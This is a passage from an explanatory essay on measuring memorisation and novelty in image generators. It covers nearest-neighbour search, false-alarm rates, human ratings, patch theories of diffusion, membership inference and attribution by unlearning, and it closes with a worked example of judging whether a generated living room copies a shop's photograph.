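where *r* is the recall, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *p* is the share of outputs that are copies.

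| Share of outputs that are copies | Precision with 90% recall and 2% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 1% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 4% |

A precision of 31% is good enough for choosing pictures to inspect. At 20 seconds a pair, one person could check all 288 in about an hour and a half. But reporting all 288 as copies would overstate the true number almost threefold.

To reach 90% precision when 1% of outputs are copies, a test needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 3,000 originals with no false alarms. With none among 500, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. In the study by Jaziri and colleagues, 1 of 100 control images reached a similarity of 0.5, which is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 5%. The tester should also measure false alarms with the full index, since a smaller set of reference images would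 produce fewer chance matches.

### Comparing scores with human ratings

The fourth test set requires people to say which generated images are new, and the wording of the question affects which quality they judge. In *Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025), 50 people compared pairs of generated images and chose the more original. The instructions asked whether they had seen or imagined such a painting before, but also whether it was interesting or valuable. *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025) combines originality ratings with four others, including liking and vividness, into one creativity score. Since a novelty score doesn't measure value, the tester should ask only how closely a picture resembles anything the person has seen.

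*Estimating Image Creativity* compares people's novelty ratings with an automatic score for 45 pictures from the web. Eleven people rated the pictures, and a program measured how much each one deviated from CIFAR-10. The pictures rated most novel had the lowest average deviation. From the least novel group to the most novel, the averages were 0.64, 0.63, 0.75, 0.61 and 0.51.

This is weak evidence against nearest-neighbour scores in general. CIFAR-10 covers only ten kinds of animal and vehicle, which is a poor substitute for what people see every day. The mean distance to several neighbours among 10 million web images, measured with SigLIP 2, might match people's judgements much better, but the study didn't test that.

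GPT-o3, a model that can interpret images, did better when the researchers asked it to rate novelty. After they converted its answers to a five-point scale, it matched the average human rating for 49% of the pictures, and for 67% when 20 new people rated the same pictures. These figures may be too favourable, because the researchers based the model's instructions on how the first group had explained its ratings of those pictures. The raters also judged novelty partly by whether a picture looked real or artificial, so in a set of generated images, people may rate a glossy finish as novel even when the content is ordinary.

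The tester should also find out how well people agree with one another, because that limits how well any score can agree with them. Suppose the average ratings from two halves of a panel correlate at 0.6. The standard formula for combining the halves gives the whole panel a reliability of 2 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75. Even a score that perfectly tracked the underlying opinion would then correlate with the panel's average at only √0.75, or about 0.87.

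Close agreement would show that the score ranks these kinds of picture roughly as these people do, but not that it detects copying, since people can't recognise most of the images in a corpus of 2 billion. A panel could easily judge the living room new because nobody on it had seen the shop's photograph. When people call a picture new but the score is low, the tester should show them the nearest neighbour and ask again.

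## What a match says about whether an image was seen in training

If the generated living room is close to the shop's photograph and the score passes these checks, a tester may want to conclude that the developers trained the model on that photograph and that the model drew on it to make the picture. A model drew on a photograph if it would have made a noticeably different picture without that photograph in its training set.

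If the index contains only training images, the model trained on the matched photograph, and the tester only has to find out whether the model drew on it to generate the image. If the index is a public web corpus standing in for a secret training set, the model may never have trained on the photograph.

### Close pictures with separate origins

Two pictures can be close because they show the same ordinary thing, as the blue skies in CIFAR-10 did, or because they share a template. SSCD wrongly matched two bar charts from MONET's sources as near-duplicates for the second reason, and did the same with two quotation pictures. If a model generates a chart in the bar charts' template, the search could return one of them at a distance of about 0.40, well inside the cut-off of 0.71, even if the model had never trained on it.

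A perceptual hash catches some of these errors. Aubin and colleagues report that the 64-digit codes of the two charts differed in 20 places, which is too many for a copy, but the codes of the quotation pictures differed in only 4. For pictures that contain writing, the tester should therefore also compare the words, by eye or with text-recognition software.

A match can come from a different file of the same photograph. If a shop's photograph appears on ten websites, the developers may have downloaded it from any of them. The tester can then conclude that the model trained on some version of the photograph, but not that the developers took it from the shop's own site.

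Sometimes the copy has nothing to do with training. Many current generators accept pictures as well as text, so a user may have supplied the photograph with the prompt. The "generated" image may even be a real photograph, which would match its own copy in LAION. For *TWIGMA*, Chen and Zou (2023) collected pictures posted on Twitter under hashtags for AI art, and they warn that some may not be AI-generated.

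### Separate training sets, nearly the same picture

Models can also produce the same picture without sharing any training images. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) shrank a collection of celebrity photographs to 80 by 80 pixels and removed near-duplicates. They divided the photographs into two sets with no image in common and trained a network of the same design on each. Then they started both networks from the same random noise and compared the resulting faces.

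| Training images per network | What the two networks produced |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of their own training images |
| 1,000 | Faces similar to a training image but distorted in places |
| 100,000 | Nearly the same face as each other, unlike any of their training images |

When each network was trained on 100,000 images, the two networks' outputs were much closer to each other than to any image in either training set. The researchers got a similar result with bedroom photographs, training each network on 20,000 images at 32 by 32 pixels. But from some starting noise, the two face networks began to diverge about halfway through generation and produced faces of different people.

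A search of the training photographs would not have produced false matches for these faces, because none of the photographs was close to them. A false match could occur if the reference corpus contained the first network's outputs, as MONET contains the outputs of three generators. A search for the second network's face would then find the nearly identical face from the first, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the second network had trained on it.

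The experiment also shows that a generated image may not depend on any particular training image. Replacing all 100,000 photographs with different ones left the generated face almost unchanged, so what the two sets had in common was enough to produce it, and removing a single photograph would have made little difference.

*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) supports this reading. It reports that models trained on separate sets of 30,000 faces produced visibly similar outputs, even when the models had different designs. A linear denoiser, which is far simpler than a neural network, also produced similar outputs. This suggests that broad statistics of the collection account for much of the resemblance.

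However, this kind of coincidence depends on shared noise. Many diffusion models start from noise and then add a little more at every step. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) retested the 2023 face networks in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, controlling the starting noise and the added noise separately. Over 100 trials, the average cosine similarity between the images was 0.91 when the added noise was the same and 0.02 when it was different. The starting noise hardly mattered. With the same added noise, the similarity was 0.93 with the same start and 0.89 with different starts.

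The starting noise does matter for some generators, because they add no noise after the start. The bedroom test at 32 by 32 pixels used this kind of method. In either case, two people using different models independently will rarely get the same noise, and a photograph isn't made from noise. Convergence is therefore a reasonable explanation for a match between two generated pictures that share a random seed (the number that sets the noise), but a poor one for a near-exact match with the shop's photograph.

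### Copied parts in a distant picture

A model may have learned from a training image even when the generated image is far from it. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* gives the example of the prompt "The Dark Side of the Moon", which typically produces prisms and rainbows like those on the cover of Pink Floyd's 1973 album. A model could hardly have learned that association without training on the cover or on pictures derived from it. But if the prism is in a new setting, the generated image as a whole may be far from every copy of the cover.

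To measure how much of a picture a model has reused, the researchers divide it into a grid of 16 pieces and compute a DINOv3 embedding of each. A piece counts as reused if it has a cosine similarity above 0.6 to any piece of the reference picture, wherever that piece is. The reuse score is the share of pieces that pass. In a check on 100 well-known images with pieces pasted in from other pictures, the score followed the true amount closely:

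| Share of the picture copied | Average reuse score |
|---|---|
| All of it | 0.97 |
| Half | 0.51 |
| A quarter | 0.27 |
| None | 0.02 |

The researchers then compared this score with PDF-Embedding, the detector that rates whole pictures from 0 to 5 for replication. Among pictures from five generators that got the top rating of 5, reuse scores ranged from 0.04, where fewer than one piece in 16 matched on average, to 0.93, where nearly every piece matched. A picture can therefore strongly resemble a famous image overall while repeating almost none of its details, and the overall rating alone couldn't distinguish such a picture from one that repeats nearly all of them.

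The amount of reuse also differed between generators. When outputs recognisably evoked a painting, album cover or photograph, the average reuse score was 0.11 for FLUX.1-schnell and 0.28 for Google's Imagen 4. Imagen 4 also evoked the references more often, in 62% of its outputs compared with 40% for FLUX.1-schnell, but the gap in reuse remained when the researchers considered only references that all the models had evoked. The researchers computed the score only for pictures that already resembled the reference under CLIP, so it could miss a copied sofa in an otherwise different room.

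Some models may build whole pictures from tiny pieces of many training images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, trace the novelty of a diffusion model's pictures to the ways the model falls short of its training task. They identify two such ways in convolutional networks, which process an image through small overlapping windows. The network changes each pixel based only on nearby pixels, and it has little information about where those pixels are in the picture.

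A model with these limits compares the noisy patch around each pixel with patches from anywhere in the training images. It then moves the pixel towards a weighted average of the pixels at the centres of those patches. The weight of a training patch *t* for a noisy patch *p* is proportional to

exp( −‖p − a·t‖² / 2(1 − a²) ),

where *a* rises from near 0 to 1 as the noise disappears. Suppose the squared distance in this formula is 1.0 for one training patch and 1.2 for another. When 1 − a² is 0.5, the closer patch gets only 1.2 times as much weight. When it is 0.01, the closer patch gets about 22,000 times as much and effectively decides the pixel. A distant part of the picture can meanwhile settle on a patch from a different training image.

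Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with a training set of two images, one all black and one all white. With windows of 3 by 3 pixels, the model can produce a huge number of black-and-white patterns, including one that is half black and half white. By the pixel distance from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, that picture is √0.5, or 0.71, from both training images. No black-and-white picture can be farther from its nearest training image, so this one gets the highest novelty score possible for such a picture, although every pixel comes from the training set.

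The theory predicts the outputs of small networks well. Kamb and Ganguli gave the same noise to their formula and to networks trained on digits, clothes, faces and CIFAR-10 pictures. The median r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, was between 0.89 and 0.96. It fell to 0.77 on CIFAR-10 for a network with attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence each other. A theory in which the model only reproduces training images scored 0.48 on the same pictures.

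Current text-to-image models rely heavily on attention, so the patch theory probably describes them less well. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) also treats explanations based on a network's design as complementary to those based on how training adjusts it.

Whether a patchwork counts as copying depends on the size of the pieces. In the last stages, the windows in Kamb and Ganguli's networks were less than about 5 pixels wide, which is too small for a matching patch to count as a copy. The pieces can be much larger when the training set is small. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a network on 100 bedroom photographs, its outputs were combinations of patches from those photographs. A search with one embedding per picture could miss this kind of copying too, because an embedding can't be very close to many unrelated sources at once.

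### Distance caused by the medium

Generated images can also be far from a corpus because they are a different kind of picture. *TWIGMA* contains 805,650 AI-generated images posted between January 2021 and March 2023. Chen and Zou compared the CLIP embeddings of these images with those of LAION images, 60,000 human artworks from the ArtBench collection, and other pictures made with Stable Diffusion. When they sorted the embeddings into four clusters, one cluster consisted mainly of LAION images, while the AI images fell into the other three. They also gave each *TWIGMA* image a nearest-neighbour score, its average cosine similarity to the five closest LAION images.

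Chen and Zou present the separation as evidence that the generators produce novel images. But ArtBench also overlapped very little with LAION, scoring 5.42 on a measure of difference that is 0 for identical collections. ArtBench includes works from as early as the 14th century, so AI generation can't explain its distance from LAION. LAION also contains pictures from WikiArt, one of ArtBench's two sources, so some ArtBench paintings probably have exact copies in LAION despite the small overall overlap.

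The medium therefore explains at least part of the distance, but probably not all of it, since the AI images also overlapped little with ArtBench. Differences in subject and style may account for some of the rest. Chen and Zou acknowledge that ArtBench has little modern or non-European art and suggest adding illustration and anime, which are common in *TWIGMA*.

Among accounts with similar numbers of followers, the 20% of images least similar to their LAION neighbours got 10% more likes than the 20% most similar. The extra likes may reflect originality, but they may also reflect subject matter, since Chen and Zou found that many of the popular outliers were sexual images in an anime style.

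A tester can measure the effect of the medium more directly. Many generators use an autoencoder to turn their compressed output into a picture, and this leaves slight traces. Passing held-out photographs through the same autoencoder adds those traces without adding new content. In an invented example, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.80 for the photographs, 0.84 for their reconstructions and 0.90 for the generated images. The autoencoder would then account for 0.04 of the 0.10 gap between the photographs and the generated images. To keep style from distorting the remaining 0.06, the tester should compare generated photographs with real photographs, and generated paintings with real paintings.

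Broken pictures can look novel too. Kamb and Ganguli's networks produced trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes. They attribute this to the late stage of generation, when each part of the picture develops without information about what lies more than a few pixels away, so separate regions can each become a leg and produce too many. A third leg may move the picture away from every pair of trousers in the corpus, which would make it score as more novel. Blur could have the same effect, though probably less so with SSCD, whose training treats heavily blurred copies as matches. Someone should label broken pictures before the tester computes an average, and the results should include how many there were.

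### Asking about training directly

Other methods start from the model itself rather than from the resemblance between two pictures.

| Method | Question it answers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour search | Which corpus images look most like this output? | The corpus |
| Membership inference | Did the model train on this image? | The image and, for the test described below, the model's weights |
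| Data attribution | Which training images influenced this output? | The training set and the model's weights, or a search system built from them |

A model tends to remove noise better from its training images than from similar images it never trained on. Kaiser and Kollmann measured this effect, and one form of membership inference relies on it.

The difference between how well a network restores training images and new ones can be too small to show whether an image was seen in training. In the experiment by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, the network trained on a single photograph restored that photograph far better than new ones. The network trained on 100,000 photographs restored new faces as well as those in its training set, at every level of noise. These results are averages, so the network could still have memorised a few photographs, but the test would reveal little about the rest. This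 fits Kaiser and Kollmann's finding that the difference shrinks as the dataset grows.

Even a perfect membership test wouldn't show whether the model drew on the photograph when it generated this living room. Data attribution addresses that question, and researchers have used it to check how well embedding similarity predicts influence.

Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, generated images with a known source. They trained Stable Diffusion further on one photograph, for example of a cat, and asked for that cat in new scenes or as a watercolour. The photograph had certainly influenced the results, even when they weren't copies. The researchers made more than 18,000 such models, some for single objects and others for artistic styles, and generated over 4 million images. They then tested whether embeddings, including CLIP, DINO and a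 copy-detection network, ranked the known source above random images from the original training set.

The embeddings identified the training photograph at rates well above chance, and further training on examples of this task improved them. But the researchers warn that measuring visual similarity "is not equivalent to attributing data influence". The test is also fairly easy, because a network that only recognises cats will rank a cat photograph above most random web images. In practice, the tester has to choose between thousands of cat photographs. Training the generator further on one photograph also gives that photograph far more influence than it would have among billions.

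Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, used a stricter test:

1. Adjust the model so that it "unlearns" the generated picture, while preserving the rest of what it has learned as far as possible.
2. For each training image, calculate influence = error after unlearning − error before. The error measures how badly the model removes noise from the image.
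3. Delete the images with the highest influence and train a new model from scratch on the others.
4. Give the new model the same text and noise, and check whether it still makes the picture.

Step 4 provides direct evidence of influence, but it requires a new model for every picture and every method tested, so the researchers used a collection of about 100,000 images instead of LAION. Unlearning did better than the earlier methods in this test and on the 2023 examples. The researchers report that embedding similarity had previously outperformed several mathematical formulas for estimating influence. Embedding similarity is a reasonable way to find candidates, but a weaker guide to influence than unlearning.

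Retraining has its own sources of error. The new model must receive the same noise at every step, since different noise can change the picture completely, but even this may not be enough. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) tested six text-to-image models and found that the same prompt and seed don't guarantee the same picture on a GPU. Processing pictures in batches changed nearly every output, and at reduced precision some were visibly worse. A fair test therefore needs a control in which the researchers delete the same number of random images, retrain and measure how much the picture changes.

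Duplicates can distort this test too. If the training set has 100 copies of the shop's photograph, deleting one of them will probably change nothing, even if the model has memorised the photograph. The researchers need to delete all 100.

An experiment on CLIP, which classifies images rather than generating them, shows that the similarity of training images can be a poor measure of their influence. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that a CLIP model correctly classified up to 69% of sketches that had duplicates in its training data, but only 35% of those whose nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38. The similar images seemed to explain CLIP's success, but its overall performance remained high when the researchers retrained it without any LAION image that was closer to a test image than anything in ImageNet's training set. Other parts of the training data must therefore have contributed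 most of that performance.

The latest attribution methods return to nearest-neighbour search. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) trained an embedding to imitate the results of unlearning, so that a generated image lies close to the training images that influenced it. A search takes a few seconds, which is at least 2,500 times faster than existing attribution methods, and gives similar or better results. They tested the method on smaller models and on Stable Diffusion with LAION.

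A tester with access to such an embedding could use it in place of SSCD and keep the rest of the procedure. The embedding would have to come from the model under test, because the same photograph may influence two models differently. Checking its results on LAION by retraining Stable Diffusion for each picture is impractical, so trust in its accuracy at that scale depends partly on the unlearning method it imitates.

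### When a match is strong evidence

The best defence of nearest-neighbour search is that a near-exact match with a distinctive photograph is very hard to explain unless the model trained on it. Wang, Efros and colleagues make a similar point when they put the influence of a single training image at nearly 100% if the output is a copy. They offer this as a judgement rather than a measurement, but the alternatives are weak in such a case. Each of these findings rules out a different one:

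| Finding | Explanation it makes unlikely |
|---|---|
| The pictures share accidental details, such as a fold in the fabric or the edge of a shadow | Two photographers took separate pictures of the same product |
| The next nearest images are much farther away | The match is an ordinary scene or a common template |
| The same details return when the model starts from different noise | The resemblance is a coincidence |
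| The matched photograph is older than any image generator | The matched picture is itself AI-generated |
| The user supplied only text, and the text doesn't mention the details | The details came from the prompt |

Accidental details are especially good evidence that a particular photograph was seen in training, because they belong to that photograph alone. A sofa's shape, colour and stitching appear in every picture of that model of sofa, so they are weak evidence about any one picture, even if they all match. The generator is much less likely to have picked up a crease in one cushion, a particular camera angle or part of a shop's watermark from a different picture.

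The living room shows how much such details can add. Suppose that 1% of the generator's outputs are copies and that 90% of copies come as close to their source as the living room does. In the invented results, about 0.25% of held-out photographs came this close to a corpus image, relative to their other neighbours. If uncopied outputs do so equally often, the chance that the living room is a copy is

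0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.0025 × 0.99) = 78%.

Suppose a crease and a shadow appear in the same places in both pictures. If copies always preserve these details, and they would coincide in only one uncopied close match in 1,000, the chance that the match is a copy rises to 99.97%. The 1 in 1,000 is a judgement, since nobody has measured how often creases coincide, but even 1 in 20 would give 98.6%.

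If only the sofa's design matches, the model has probably trained on pictures of that sofa, but they could have come from the manufacturer, a customer's review or another shop. Someone who needs to know whether the model trained on this shop's photograph should look for the crease.
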